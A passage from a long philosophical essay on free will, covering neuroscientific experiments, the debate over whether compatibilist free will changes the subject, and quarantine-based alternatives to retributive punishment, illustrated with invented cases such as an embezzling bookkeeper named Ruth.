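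The experiment shows that the feeling of authorship can be mistaken, but the further conclusion doesn't follow. People sometimes see things that aren't there and miss things that are, but when they do see an object, the object normally causes the experience. The effect was also modest. When participants hadn't produced the movement, their average rating of authorship never passed the middle of the scale, so the trick made them less sure that they hadn't produced it but didn't convince them that they had.

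Even if the feeling of willing were an inference, the intention could still be a cause. Forming an intention and becoming aware of it are probably different brain processes, and the second may well follow the first. Some philosophers and scientists think that consciousness matters earlier, by bringing together information from different parts of the mind that can then inform a decision. On that view, it would not threaten Ruth's freedom if she had made her decision on Friday half a second before she knew it, because she had been consciously comparing a car with other people's deposits for weeks.

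The experiments depend on conscious thought having effects. Libet's students waited for the spot to go round once, moved their right hands, and reported the spot's position because they had understood his instructions. An unconscious fluctuation may have fixed the exact moment of each movement, but it doesn't explain why they sat in a laboratory and flexed a wrist 40 times.

Social psychology gives a better reason to worry. People's choices may often have causes that they don't know about and would reject if they did, such as a prejudice or a wish to think well of themselves. If so, those choices may not respond to reasons in the way compatibilists require. It is unclear how common this is. Measures of implicit bias, for instance, predict behaviour poorly, and people have a fair idea of their own biases. When a choice does have a hidden cause of this kind, that is a reason to doubt that the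 particular choice was free. It gives little reason to doubt that Ruth chose freely, because she knew perfectly well what she wanted and why.

### Is the noise real chance?

Schurger's model attributes the timing of people's movements to random fluctuations, but this doesn't establish the indeterminism libertarians need, because "random" describes the model. A computer could generate the model's noise with a deterministic rule, and the curves would fit just as well. Fluctuations in a real brain may likewise result from millions of small causes that nobody has measured.

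No single experiment is likely to show whether chance affects what people choose. If researchers could record every neuron in Ruth's brain and predicted all her choices correctly, chance would evidently make no difference to what she chooses. But if their predictions failed, they couldn't tell whether the cause was chance or something they had overlooked. They couldn't return her brain to exactly the same state and watch again, as the replay argument imagines God doing. Even if they traced a choice to a quantum event at a synapse, their observations would still be consistent with Bohm's deterministic version of quantum mechanics.

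The computer scientist Scott Aaronson thinks part of the question of free will can be tested. In *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine*, he asks how well a device that obeys the laws of physics could predict what a brain will do without destroying it. Niels Bohr suspected in 1932 that we would kill an animal if we tried to find out what each atom contributes to its life. Quantum mechanics rules out making a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state. Aaronson considers it an unsolved scientific problem whether such limits matter for brains or only for much smaller things.

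Aaronson reserves the word "freedom" for unpredictability to which nobody could reliably assign probabilities. Ordinary randomness doesn't qualify. A radioactive atom is unpredictable, but we know the odds that it will decay, and he thinks a brain with known odds would be as mechanistic as a computer with a random-number generator. Balaguer disagrees, because he thinks the right sort of undetermined choice would be free even if it had definite odds. Aaronson adds that his kind of unpredictability is at most necessary for free will. That seems wise, since it is hard to see why Ruth should deserve more blame for stealing because nobody could work out the odds that she would.

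### Mitchell and Sapolsky

Two scientists have drawn opposite conclusions from much the same biology. Kevin Mitchell argues in *Free Agents* (2023) that noise in the brain leaves room for people to be causes. Ion channels open and close erratically and synapses often fail to pass on a signal, so the microscopic state of a brain doesn't fix what the brain will do next. Nervous systems have evolved to cope with this. Neurons respond to broad patterns in other neurons' activity and ignore most of the detail. An animal is wired to respond to these patterns as it does because of what they mean to it, such as food or danger. Animals can also exploit noise, for example by using it to generate new options and then choosing among them according to their goals.

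The account of meaning is the most persuasive part of this. If Ruth's neurons respond to a pattern that represents other people's money, then what the pattern represents affects what she does, and it would be misleading to say that only the chemistry matters. But none of this requires real chance. List makes a similar point about patterns and levels for a deterministic world, and a deterministic source of noise could generate new options just as well. Mitchell would answer that if the microscopic details fixed everything, the whole person would have nothing left to do. That is the old argument that physical causes leave no room for mental ones, and it is no weaker if the physical causes are partly random.

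Robert Sapolsky, a neurobiologist, denies in *Determined* (2023) that we have free will. He traces an act back from the neurons that fired a second before it, through that morning's hormones and the stresses of recent months, to adolescence, childhood, the womb, genes and culture. To prove him wrong, he says, someone would have to find a neuron, or a brain, whose behaviour was independent of this history. He thinks the debate over Libet's timing experiments hardly matters, because it concerns only when an intention appears, not how the person came to have it.

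Sapolsky is right about Libet, and nobody will meet his challenge to find a neuron that acts independently of a person's history. But few people who believe in free will think they have to. A neuron independent of Ruth's history couldn't help her remember whose money it was or what she had promised the owner. Compatibilists think freedom consists in using such a history well. Libertarians can answer that most of Sapolsky's evidence concerns influences that make an act more or less likely, which doesn't show that the act was determined. A terrible childhood makes violence more likely, for example, but most people who have one don't become violent. Sapolsky can reply that we would find further causes if we looked for what made the difference. Perhaps we would, but he would then be assuming determinism to interpret the evidence, so he couldn't also use the evidence to prove it.

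Sapolsky concludes from biology that no one deserves blame, but this conclusion also requires the premise that people can't deserve blame for what comes from causes they didn't choose. Brain scans neither support nor refute that premise. Pereboom defends it too, and compatibilists reject it.

### How much is left to argument

The evidence strongly supports the claim that choices have physical causes. The best evidence comes from intervening in the brain, since a signal that merely precedes a choice might not cause it. Fried and colleagues mention that surgeons can give a patient an urge to move by electrically stimulating the parietal cortex. No experiment has shown that physical causes explain choices completely, leaving nothing for a soul or an agent-cause to do, but that is a reasonable conclusion from how well physical explanations have worked so far.

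The claim that conscious intentions do nothing has lost most of the support it once seemed to have. The gap Libet found between the start of brain activity and the conscious intention to move may be a product of averaging, and it concerns movements that people have no reason to make at one moment rather than another. It is still unknown whether choices are determined, so neuroscience neither supports nor refutes libertarianism about free will.

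This does very little to weaken scepticism about desert. The experiments give Pereboom no reason to believe in agent-causes, and the rest of his case, including the manipulation argument, is philosophical and doesn't depend on what neuroscientists find.

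## Does compatibilist free will change the subject?

Neuroscience leaves people with the capacities that compatibilists care about, such as recognising reasons and acting on them. Many critics agree that these capacities obviously exist, but say that compatibilists have no right to call them free will, because that is the name of something else, which doesn't exist.

The complaint goes back at least to 1788, when Immanuel Kant called an early form of compatibilism a "wretched subterfuge". Its defenders said that people act freely when the causes of their acts, such as desires, lie inside them. Kant answered that a clockwork roasting spit also turns by itself once somebody has wound it up. In 1884 William James wrote that the compatibilists of his day, whom he called soft determinists, had lost the real question, whether the future is open, in a "quagmire of evasion". He thought that calling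 people free in some other sense didn't answer it.

Kant's comparison is a weak objection to modern compatibilism, because a roasting spit can't respond to reasons for and against turning. James's complaint is harder to answer. Someone who learns that Ruth responds to reasons still doesn't know whether she could have left the money alone, given everything that was true on Friday morning.

### Atlantis and the sun

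Sam Harris, an American neuroscientist and author who denies that we have free will, makes the same complaint in *The Marionette's Lament* (2014). He imagines a world where nearly everyone believes in the lost kingdom of Atlantis. Some philosophers announce that Atlantis is real because it is the island of Sicily. Sicily fits most of what people have said about Atlantis, and the philosophers dismiss some of the rest as crazy. But people were fascinated by Atlantis largely because an advanced civilisation was supposed to have vanished under the sea, and nothing like that happened to Sicily.

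Harris was answering Dennett's review of his book *Free Will*, later republished as *Reflections on Sam Harris’ “Free Will”* (2017). Dennett had compared free will to the sun. People used to think the sun went round the earth, but when they learned that it doesn't, they didn't conclude that there was no sun. Dennett admits that the popular notion of free will is a mess. Philosophers are trying to improve it, he says, so Harris can't object that their version isn't the popular one. Scientists likewise study memory and attention without accepting everything people ordinarily believe about the mind.

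Harris replies by comparing free will to the belief that the sun goes round the earth, which astronomers refuted rather than improved. Thoughts, efforts and reasoning are the "suns" of the mind in this comparison, and he has never denied that they exist. Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, later described free will as a powerful but vulnerable ability to control oneself, which people can have whether or not determinism is true. Harris would presumably answer that this ability is real but isn't what people mean by free will.

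Neither comparison can settle the argument. If "free will" names something people do, as "sun" names something in the sky, a better theory can correct their beliefs about it. But if it names a theory of what they do, and that theory is false, the term refers to nothing. Dennett says the answer depends entirely on who gets to decide how to use the term. Some philosophers have looked for a less arbitrary answer in theories of reference, which explain how words come to refer to things.

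These theories matter to the dispute only if the ordinary concept contains an error. The survey evidence for such an error is mixed, but suppose people think of free will as an undetermined power to choose, and nobody has this power.

### "Anna acted freely"

Ruth's honest colleague, Anna, noticed the altered ledger. She liked Ruth and thought about keeping quiet, but she told the owner because the customers needed their money back. Nobody had pressured her. Did Anna act freely?

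On a descriptive convention, a word stands for whatever fits the description that people associate with it. David Lewis worked out an account of this kind for the terms of scientific theories. We collect the central claims that a theory makes about something, and the term refers to whatever makes those claims true. For free action, the claims might be these:

1. It comes from the agent's own reasons.
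2. Nobody forces the agent to do it.
3. It can make the agent deserve praise or blame.
4. The agent could have done something else even if everything before the choice had been exactly the same.

If the convention is strict, an action has to fit all four claims to count as free. We are supposing that no action fits the fourth, so "Anna acted freely" is false, just as it is false that a burning log gives off phlogiston.

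Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam popularized a different convention, the causal-historical one. Someone introduces a word for whatever kind of thing certain examples belong to, which philosophers call an initial baptism, and later speakers learn the word from earlier ones. None of them needs a correct description of that kind. Putnam imagined discovering that cats are robots controlled by Martians. He thought we should then say that cats are robots, not that there are no cats.

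In *A Discretionary Case for Preservationism about Free Will*, McCormick (2022) credits Mark Heller with extending this idea to free will in 1996. Heller proposes that we begin with clear examples of free action and try to discover what they have in common. If it is responsiveness to reasons, Anna's action probably belongs to the same kind, and "Anna acted freely" is true even if she believes that her choice was undetermined. Heller also thinks that philosophers are too quick to reject a theory of free will when an imaginary case counts against it. Such cases test whether the theory matches our concept, and nobody could have learned about the Martians by examining the concept of a cat.

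This convention doesn't guarantee that a word refers to anything. Suppose Johann Becher, a founder of the phlogiston theory, had pointed at rust and then at smoke, and had used "phlogiston" to name the substance that rusting and burning both release. The name would still have referred to nothing, because there is no such substance.

There are also options between these two. Lewis didn't insist that every claim in a theory be true, and in 1998 Frank Jackson took a similarly relaxed view of free will. Jackson said his own unreflective idea of free action conflicts with determinism. But he thought compatibilists had described something close enough to the ordinary idea to count as a natural extension of it, and that it does the job we give the concept in matters of responsibility and punishment. On this view, Anna acted freely, provided the compatibilist's substitute can do that job.

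Hartry Field's 1973 idea of partial reference gives another result. Physicists after Newton distinguished a body's rest mass, which doesn't depend on its speed, from its relativistic mass, which does. Some of what Newton said about mass is true only of rest mass and some only of relativistic mass, so Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to both. A sentence containing such a word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "Free" might similarly refer partially to an undetermined power and partially to responsiveness to reasons.

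The four conventions agree about Owen, who took the firm's cash box in his sleep, but not about Anna.

| Convention | "Anna acted freely" | "Owen acted freely" |
|---|---|---|
| Strict description | False, because nobody has the undetermined power | False |
| Near enough (Jackson) | True, if responsiveness to reasons does enough of the concept's job | False |
| Causal-historical (Heller) | True, if clear examples of free action share a nature that hers has too | False |
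| Partial reference (Field) | Neither true nor false | False |

### Near enough for what?

Pereboom asks, in almost the same words as Jackson, whether Vargas's revised concept of responsibility is near enough to the ordinary one. In her 2013 paper on Vargas, McCormick calls this the reference-anchoring problem. If the new concept isn't tied closely enough to the old one, revisionists are no longer talking about responsibility.

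McKenna raises a deeper version of the problem by doubting that responsibility is anything beyond our concept of it. Chemists could revise the concept of water because they could study water and discover what it is made of. If McKenna is right, revisionists about responsibility have nothing to study. But people can also revise a concept by reasoning about it, as mathematicians did with continuity. McCormick says it isn't obvious, though, what the corresponding reasons for changing our concept of responsibility would be.

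She answers both versions by saying that revisionists start from the concept's function, which is mainly to regulate judgements about who deserves praise and blame. If they keep a concept with that function, they are talking about the same thing as their critics. Vargas also has a fallback. He distinguishes connotational revision, which drops beliefs that never helped to fix what the word refers to, from denotational revision, which drops some that did, so that the word comes to refer to something new. Vargas thinks that the dispute over denotational revision would be merely terminological, as long as the new thing plays the same part in our inferences, attitudes and practices. He could call it "responsibility*" and ask what we would lose by giving up the original.

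A retributivist can object that the original was supposed to make it right for Ruth to suffer simply because of what she did, and Vargas's replacement doesn't do that. The replacement does serve other purposes, such as giving the owner a reason to blame Ruth and not Owen. Whether it is close enough to the original therefore depends on which purpose matters most.

Harris and Dennett disagree about much the same thing. They agree that people can plan, learn and respond to reasons, that a psychopath differs from a morally healthy person, and that indeterminism wouldn't help. Dennett calls Harris "a compatibilist in everything but name". But Harris thinks that ordinary people want free will partly because it would justify hating evildoers, and that nothing Dennett describes could justify this. Dennett's version leaves out something important if the concept is partly meant to justify hatred, but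 very little if what matters is distinguishing Anna from Owen.

### Can both sides be right?

Nichols thinks that people use both main conventions and switch between them. He and his colleagues Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon tested this with stories about kinds of thing, including the catoblepas, a bull-like animal that writers once described as having scales on its back and a gaze that killed. Nothing fits the description, but it originated in reports of wildebeest. People tended to reject the sentence "Catoblepas exist", which suggests a descriptive convention, but to accept "Catoblepas are wildebeest", which suggests a causal-historical one. According to Caruso, the researchers concluded that speakers regularly use different conventions in different kinds of sentence.

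The second answer can be interpreted another way. Someone who doesn't believe that Father Christmas exists may still say that he is really Saint Nicholas, meaning only that the stories began with the saint. Some participants may have meant something similar about wildebeest, in which case they never changed conventions.

If Nichols is right, though, Galen Strawson and Vargas don't contradict each other. When Strawson says free will doesn't exist, he has a description in mind, and nothing fits it. When Vargas says free will isn't what we thought, he assumes the term refers to something despite our mistakes. Both claims can be true, just as one person can truly say there is a bank nearby and another, thinking of rivers, that there isn't. Nichols adds that we can choose between these conventions for using the term according to our practical interests.

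He admits that this makes the dispute over whether free will exists less important. McCormick names Kane and Vargas among the philosophers who criticised his view in 2017. Revisionists have a clear motive to resist it, since they want people to adopt one improved concept rather than alternate between it and a defective one.

### Did the word name an experience?

Caruso accepts for the sake of argument that reference is ambiguous, but he thinks "free will" fails to refer under both conventions. His argument depends on the initial baptism, when people first introduced the term. They could not name free will by pointing at it, as they could with a whale. Caruso suggests that they named it through their experience of choosing, and that this experience is libertarian. If the experience is of an undetermined power that we lack, the term has never referred to anything.

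Caruso argues that the experience of acting freely came before the concept of free will. He imagines people who respond to reasons but never feel that they are acting freely. Something like this happens to people using a Ouija board, who move the pointer themselves, often skilfully, but feel that someone else is moving it. If all our actions felt like that, he thinks, nobody would have invented the concept of free will. He also doubts that practices of praise and blame pick out any single ability that people could have named "free will", because some honour cultures punish people for what their relatives did.

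There is limited evidence that the experience of choosing is libertarian. The older survey about what people mean by "I could have chosen otherwise" drew mostly compatibilist answers, but its participants weren't tested on whether they understood determinism. Honma, Inarimori and Miyazono describe later experiments by Oisín Deery, Matt Bedke and Nichols, published in 2013, that included such a test. Some participants imagined choosing between two charities, while others made a real choice, knowing that money would go to the charity they picked. Those who agreed that it felt as if they could choose either one then read an explanation of determinism and answered test questions about it. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that, if determinism is true, they couldn't really have chosen differently, whatever it felt like. The average rating was 5.6 for imagined choices and 5.8 for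 real ones.

The researchers also tested whether the feeling of having options might just be not yet knowing what one will do, which determinism allows. They asked people to press one of two buttons, only one of which paid five cents. One group answered the same sort of questions as before and again tended to say that determinism would make the feeling of having options false (5.3). A second group, who had agreed that they didn't know which button paid, tended to deny that determinism would mean they had known (2.7). So people treated determinism as compatible with ignorance but not with the feeling of having options.

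Honma and colleagues point out that this is the wrong sort of ignorance. Compatibilists say that people who are deciding don't know which option they will choose, which is different from not knowing which will turn out better. Honma and colleagues also worry that reading about determinism may have changed how participants remembered their experience, and that some may have guessed their answers on the test. The philosopher Terence Horgan suspects a more basic confusion, in which people notice that they don't experience their choices as determined but report that they experience them as *not* determined. Since each average came from only about 35 to 40 people, the experiments are suggestive at best.

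Even if the experience is libertarian, Caruso's conclusion doesn't follow. Kripke pointed out that people pick out heat by the sensation it causes, though the sensation doesn't reveal that heat is the motion of molecules. People may likewise have used the experience of choosing to pick out whatever ability they were exercising at the time, which could be responsiveness to reasons. To reach his conclusion, Caruso has to say that they named the ability the experience seems to show them, whether or not such an ability exists. But that would be picking out the ability by a description, so, as McCormick objects, he has brought back the descriptive convention while claiming to use the other one.

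McCormick adds that if our ancestors used "free will" to name an undetermined power that nobody has, we can still use the term for a closely related ability that people do have. This seems right about language, but accepting it means conceding that the subject has changed. McCormick thinks such a change is harmless as long as we announce it and argue for it, and Harris's complaint about Dennett is partly that Dennett doesn't do this.

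### Free action as a natural kind

Deery, who helped to run the experiments, thinks that the experience of choosing is partly libertarian but that free will exists anyway. He borrows an idea about colour from David Chalmers. An apple looks as if it has a simple redness spread over its surface. It would be perfectly red only in an ideal world where colours were exactly as they look, but we call it red in our world because it has whatever property normally causes that experience. According to Honma and colleagues, Deery says that the experience of choosing likewise has an ideal content, which only an undetermined choice could satisfy, and an ordinary content, which requires only whatever features usually underlie the experience. Deery identifies these features with the most sophisticated goal-directed behaviour that people show.

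He argues that free actions form a natural kind, a grouping that exists in nature and not just in our habits of speech. Members of a species share many features because something, such as common descent, keeps those features together. If something similar keeps the features of free actions together, then the clear examples have a common nature, as Heller's argument requires. "Anna acted freely" would then be true even if physicists proved determinism.

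This is the most developed causal-historical account of free will, but it makes strong assumptions. McCormick finds Deery's arguments for them persuasive but still prefers a case for free will that doesn't need them. Being a natural kind also doesn't make something morally important. If biologists and psychologists proved that Ruth's theft and Anna's report to the owner belonged to the same kind of action as every other deliberate choice, we would know what "free" refers to, but we still wouldn't know whether Ruth deserved to suffer for the theft.

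### Victims and the undeserving

McCormick thinks that moral concerns should decide which convention we use. She imagines a village healer whose neighbours accuse her of witchcraft. The healer's friend says that witches don't exist, meaning that nobody has made a pact with the devil. A scholar who wants to learn about herbal remedies says that witches do exist and that the healer is one, meaning that she knows traditional medicine. On Nichols's view both sentences could be true, but the scholar's could get the healer killed. McCormick concludes that when so much is at stake, everyone should adopt the convention that serves the more important concern, which in this case is the friend's convention.

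McCormick thinks eliminativists use a strict description of free will because they want to prevent undeserved harm, while preservationists care more about victims. Someone who wrongs another person implies that the victim doesn't matter, and if nobody holds the wrongdoer responsible, that insult goes unchallenged. McCormick's example is Vlad, an autocrat on trial for war crimes. Yulia, a witness, lost her only child in an airstrike, and Vlad's troops assaulted her with his encouragement. His lawyers argue that he isn't responsible for his genes or his brutal upbringing, so he didn't act freely in the sense that punishment requires. The tribunal can't find both that he acted freely in that sense and that he didn't. McCormick says it should side with Yulia, and that we should use "free will" in the way that makes her accusation true.

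She grants that Vlad may not deserve his punishment in the basic sense, which weakens the argument considerably. If "Vlad acted freely" is true only because we chose a convention that makes it true, we can't infer from it that he deserves to suffer. His lawyers could accept the sentence and make the same plea in different words. Whatever convention it adopted about "free", the tribunal would still have to decide whether Yulia's claim on it justifies harming a man who may not deserve the harm.

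The comparison with witches also works against McCormick. She says that there are no victims when the scholar stops calling the healer a witch. But accusers at witch trials often believed that witchcraft had made them ill or killed their children, and they too wanted someone to take their suffering seriously. McCormick can answer that the healer hadn't harmed them, whereas Vlad did harm Yulia. That difference is important, but sceptics already accept it. Pereboom can agree that Vlad knowingly did terrible things, that Yulia matters as much as anyone, and that others should protest on her behalf. He denies only that Vlad would deserve to suffer.

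McCormick challenges eliminativists to say what they would tell Yulia if Vlad went unpunished. This is a fair challenge that most people will find forceful, though perhaps less so in Ruth's case, where the victims mainly want their deposits back. If the right convention for a word's meaning depends on whose claims are weightier, the meaning could change from one crime to the next, which would be odd.

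### Doing without the word

Chalmers recommends testing whether a dispute may be merely verbal by having the parties stop using the disputed word and seeing whether they still disagree. If Vargas and Pereboom gave up the words "free will", they would agree that Ruth responded to reasons and that she doesn't deserve to suffer in the basic sense, but they would still disagree about whether the owner should resent her. Even without those words, Pereboom and a compatibilist who believes in basic desert would also disagree about whether Ruth deserves to suffer, since the compatibilist thinks that her knowing misuse of her capacities is enough to make her deserve it.

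Theories of reference support Vargas's point that people can be wrong about free will without being wrong that it exists. Beyond this, they mostly don't settle whether compatibilist free will changes the subject. Jackson and Vargas ask what role the concept plays, Nichols appeals to our practical interests, and McCormick weighs moral concerns. Each of them needs a view about which role of the concept matters most, and people who disagree about desert will disagree about that too.

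The choice of words still has practical effects. If the owner tells Anna that nobody has free will, she may think he means that her reasons made no difference to her actions, which is false. If he tells a court that Ruth acted freely, the court may take him to mean that she deserves to suffer, which is the point in dispute. He could avoid both misunderstandings by saying that Ruth knew whose money it was, that nobody forced her, and that she could respond to reasons. The court would then have to argue openly about what those facts justify.

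## Criminal justice without basic desert

A court that must decide what Ruth's capacities justify may well turn to retributivism. On Michael Moore's version, the court should punish her because, and only because, she deserves it, and deterring other bookkeepers would be only a welcome side effect.

*Justice without Retribution* (Caruso, 2020) distinguishes weak, moderate and strong retributivism. Weak retributivists say that the state may punish only people who deserve it, and needs some further reason to do so. Moderate retributivists say that desert is reason enough, although other considerations can outweigh it. Strong retributivists say that the state must punish everyone who deserves it. Kant thought that a people about to leave their island and scatter across the world should first execute the last murderer in their prison, even though his death would not protect or deter anyone.

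Moderate and strong retributivists need basic desert. If desert depended on a practice's good effects, as Vargas holds, a murderer would no longer deserve punishment once the society dissolved. If nobody deserves to suffer in the basic sense, these retributivists have no justification for punishing anyone. That would matter a good deal in the United States, where several sentencing guidelines base the amount of punishment on desert and the Supreme Court has called retribution the primary justification for the death penalty.

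Even if people do deserve something in the basic sense, they may not deserve prison. According to Daily Philosophy's *Retributivism and Uncertainty*, some retributivists think what offenders ultimately deserve is to feel guilty, and so favour something much like restorative justice. In *Crime, Protection, and Compassion*, Pereboom (2021) notes that T. M. Scanlon thinks wrongdoers deserve at most to have others withdraw their good will. Even Nichols, who treats retribution as a basic norm, thinks it is too weak to justify prison or execution, because it competes with the norm against harming people.

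Pereboom also doubts that giving people what they deserve is the state's job. If it were, the state would seem to have as much reason to pay Anna for her honesty as to imprison Ruth for her theft.

### The burden of proof

Caruso has an argument for readers who remain unconvinced by scepticism about free will:

1. Legal punishment does severe harm, so its justification must meet a high standard of proof. If there is a significant chance that the justification is unsound, punishing is, on the face of it, seriously wrong.
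2. Retributivists justify punishment by assuming that offenders are responsible in the basic desert sense.
3. If the case for this assumption falls short of the standard, retributive punishment is, on the face of it, seriously wrong.
4. The case falls far short, because libertarian and compatibilist theories both face powerful objections that remain unresolved.
5. So retributive punishment is unjustified.

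Caruso first argues that when someone's liberty depends on a philosophical claim, the claim should be proved beyond reasonable doubt. Prosecutors who want to take away someone's liberty must already meet this standard, whereas in a civil case about money, the side with the better evidence wins. It would be odd to require a jury to be nearly certain that Ruth moved the money, but let the court merely guess that people deserve to suffer for such things.

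The fourth step needs different support against each theory. Against libertarians, Caruso uses Vargas's point that nobody has shown that the brain events their theory requires occur. Compatibilists rely on capacities that everyone agrees Ruth has, so the doubt is whether those capacities are enough to make her deserve prison.

Stephen Morse, an American legal scholar and a compatibilist, places the burden of proof on those who deny responsibility. He expects the free will debate to keep producing good arguments for every position. Meanwhile, he thinks a lawyer may start from an attractive moral view and adopt any reasonable metaphysics that supports it. Morse will continue to believe in robust responsibility until someone produces an argument against it that everyone would accept. Caruso replies with a precautionary principle. He argues that just as governments may act against a plausible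 danger before scientists are certain of it, courts should avoid inflicting severe harm based on a disputed theory.

Caruso is right that those who want to inflict harm should have to justify it, but his standard of proof "beyond reasonable doubt" may be too high. Juries apply that standard to facts, and few contested moral theories could meet it. Shaw (2024) argues that those who would replace punishment with another form of severe coercion face the same standard. Locking people up for public safety also takes years from their lives, so it needs a justification at least as secure as the one Caruso demands from retributivists.

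### Confinement without desert

Pereboom thinks the right of self-defence provides one, and he explains how by comparing dangerous offenders to people with dangerous diseases:

1. Nobody deserves, in the basic sense, to suffer for a crime.
2. Many carriers of dangerous diseases are not responsible in any sense for being infected. A child may have caught a deadly virus before she was born.
3. We may still quarantine the child, because people have a right to protect themselves and others.
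4. For the same reason, we may confine a dangerous offender who doesn't deserve it.

The comparison limits what the state may do. Doctors may not treat the child more harshly than safety requires, and if her disease were only moderately dangerous, they might have no right to isolate her at all. The state therefore may not make a prisoner's life worse than it must to contain the danger, and for minor offences it may have to settle for monitoring. We also owe it to the child to try to cure her, and Pereboom thinks we owe it to prisoners to try to rehabilitate them.

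He uses the example of an intruder to show why self-defence justifies confinement but not punishment. If a man breaks into your house intending to kill you, you may knock him out if that is the only way to stop him. Once you have tied him up, you may no longer hit him, even if you had threatened to, because he can't hurt you. A convicted offender is like the tied-up man, since he is already in custody and isolating him is enough to protect people.

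Ruth is hardly dangerous in this way. The state could protect other firms by barring her from bookkeeping, but Pereboom suspects that the threat of losing a job would not deter well-off people from embezzlement. He therefore allows somewhat heavier penalties, such as fines or a few months in prison, if they deter many more people or make deterrence much cheaper. These penalties must still allow the offender to live a reasonably flourishing life.

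In that case Ruth would suffer partly to frighten other bookkeepers, although she doesn't deserve it. Pereboom answers with an idea from the philosopher Victor Tadros. Someone who breaks his aunt's vase by accident should replace it, even though he doesn't deserve the expense. Offenders collectively make a costly justice system necessary, so they may owe society something too. This is a good reason for Ruth to repay the £9,000 and perhaps to pay a fine. It is less clear that such a debt could require her to spend months in prison.

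Caruso's public health-quarantine model builds on Pereboom's comparison. Health officials resort to quarantine after prevention has failed, and Caruso thinks the state should use prison the same way. The justice system's main task would be to reduce the causes of crime, such as poverty, homelessness, abuse, addiction and poor schooling. When the state has to restrict someone, the principle of least infringement requires it to choose the least restrictive measure that keeps people safe. *Retributivism, free will skepticism and the public health-quarantine model*, Caruso's replies to his critics, adds a principle of normality, under which prisoners lose their liberty but keep their other rights, including the right to vote.

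### One violent offender, three sets of rules

Lee, who is 24, stabs a stranger outside a pub and nearly kills him. Assessors estimate a 40 per cent chance that he would commit another violent offence within five years of release. Suppose a retributive court thinks he deserves 12 years, that six years would deter other people as well as any longer sentence, and that the authorities consider a risk below 10 per cent low enough for supervised release. All the figures are invented.

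| | Retributive rules | Deterrent rules | Quarantine rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 12 years, for what he did | Six years, for its effect on others | No fixed term, but regular reviews and a normal limit of about 20 years |
| Conditions | As harsh as he deserves | Unpleasant enough to deter | As close to ordinary life as safety allows, with treatment |
| If treatment cuts his risk to 8 per cent after four years | He stays until year 12 | He stays until year six | He leaves under supervision |
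| If his risk stays at 40 per cent | He leaves after 12 years | He leaves after six years | He stays for as long as the state can prove the danger |

Real systems usually mix these rules. A court might set 12 years as the most Lee deserves and let a parole board release him earlier.

Only the quarantine rules here respond to what happens to Lee in prison, but they depend heavily on predictions. If the state releases 100 men whose risk is 8 per cent, about eight of them will commit another violent offence within five years. If it holds 100 men whose risk is 40 per cent, about 60 of them would not have committed one in that time. The comparison with disease doesn't tell us how much risk justifies detention. Retributivists don't need to decide this, because they base Lee's sentence on what he has already done.

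### Dangerous people who have done nothing

We may confine the child with the virus even though she hasn't done anything wrong. Critics ask why the state couldn't then also confine someone judged dangerous from a brain scan or a questionnaire. A retributivist can object that this person is innocent, but as Smilansky and McCormick point out, everyone, including Lee, is innocent on the sceptic's view.

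Caruso (2023) answers in *Preemptive Incapacitation, Victim's Rights, Desert, and Respect for Persons* that "innocent" can also mean simply that someone didn't commit the crime. If Fred shot Bertrand, the state may not detain Sally for it, because she isn't the threat. This deals with mistaken identity, but McCormick is worried about people who are likely to become violent.

Caruso relies on a presumption of harmlessness to protect people who have committed no crime from detention, much as the presumption of innocence protects them from punishment. He adds that screening can be invasive, that governments would misuse the power, and that tests raise too many false alarms. Suppose, for illustration, that 20 people in every 1,000 will become violent, and that a test correctly flags 90 per cent of them but also flags 10 per cent of everyone else. It will flag 18 dangerous people and 98 harmless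 ones.

Better tests would weaken that argument, so Caruso needs a reason that doesn't depend on the tests' failures. He appeals to reasons-responsiveness. He and Pereboom imagine a man who has unknowingly taken a drug that makes it virtually certain he will murder someone within a week. Caruso would detain him, mainly because the drug has destroyed his ability to respond to reasons. A competent adult, he argues, might still change his mind, and we should respect his freedom to do so. But Lee is competent too, and the state would detain him because of what he might do next. Caruso can reply that the stabbing is much better evidence than a questionnaire. That is true, but it makes the difference between the two cases one of degree.

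Pereboom is more willing to detain people early. He thinks the state should be able to detain a competent person who demonstrably intends to harm someone, such as Prosenjit Poddar, who killed Tatiana Tarasoff in 1969 after telling his therapist that he wanted to. Most retributivists Caruso has asked would also detain the drugged man, although he doesn't deserve punishment, so they too need a rule about when danger is enough to justify detention.

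### Offenders who pose no further risk

Suppose a man murders his wife for her money, and everyone is certain that he will never hurt anyone again. Quarantine gives the state no reason to hold him. Pereboom says that such cases are probably very rare. He adds that the threat of losing the money would deter people from killing for an inheritance, and that a limited prison sentence might also help.

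Many people will find this answer shocking, because Pereboom's short sentences last months, which seems to treat the murdered wife's life as having little value. Pereboom can say that the state should condemn the murder in the strongest terms and make the killer give up everything he gained, but not that the killer ought to suffer in proportion to what he did. Someone who is certain that the killer should spend decades in prison, even if this would protect and deter nobody, has a reason to reject Pereboom's view, but this certainty is itself the belief in basic desert, so it isn't independent evidence for that belief.

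### Limits on punishment, and respect for persons

Retributivists say that desert also protects offenders, because if Lee deserves 12 years, the state may not hold him for 13. Michael Corrado, who shares Caruso's scepticism, fears that quarantine removes this protection, because the state could hold Lee for life if he never became safe to release. Corrado also worries about how much discretion quarantine would give officials.

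Caruso replies that proportionality is too vague to protect anyone. Retributivists agree that murder is a grave wrong but disagree about what punishment it deserves. When he wrote, one in seven prisoners in the United States was serving a life sentence or a term longer than a normal life. A court gave Terry Nichols, an accomplice in the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, 161 life sentences. Caruso recommends a limit of about 20 years, which the state could extend only by proving at regular intervals that the person is still dangerous. Norway has a similar rule. Anders Breivik, who killed 77 people there in 2011, received 21 years, and the state can add five years at a time while he remains a threat.

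These comparisons show that a system can endorse proportionality and still be brutal, but not that quarantine would be safer under the same politicians, who could decide that more people are dangerous. Caruso's strongest protection is probably his rule on the burden of proof, which a retributive system could also adopt.

The other complaint is that quarantine insults offenders by treating them like carriers of a virus. On a view that goes back to Kant, punishment at least treats Lee as someone who made a choice. Strawson might say that Caruso takes the objective attitude toward Lee. Caruso answers that whether people respond to reasons matters a great deal in his model, because it affects both how dangerous they are and how to help them change. Staff can argue with Lee and ask him to face what he did.

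Treatment is a harder case. Caruso says that offenders may refuse therapy, but that the state may still restrict them if they remain dangerous. If an offender can leave only after therapy, his consent to it isn't entirely free. Prisoners who attend courses to impress a parole board are in much the same position today.

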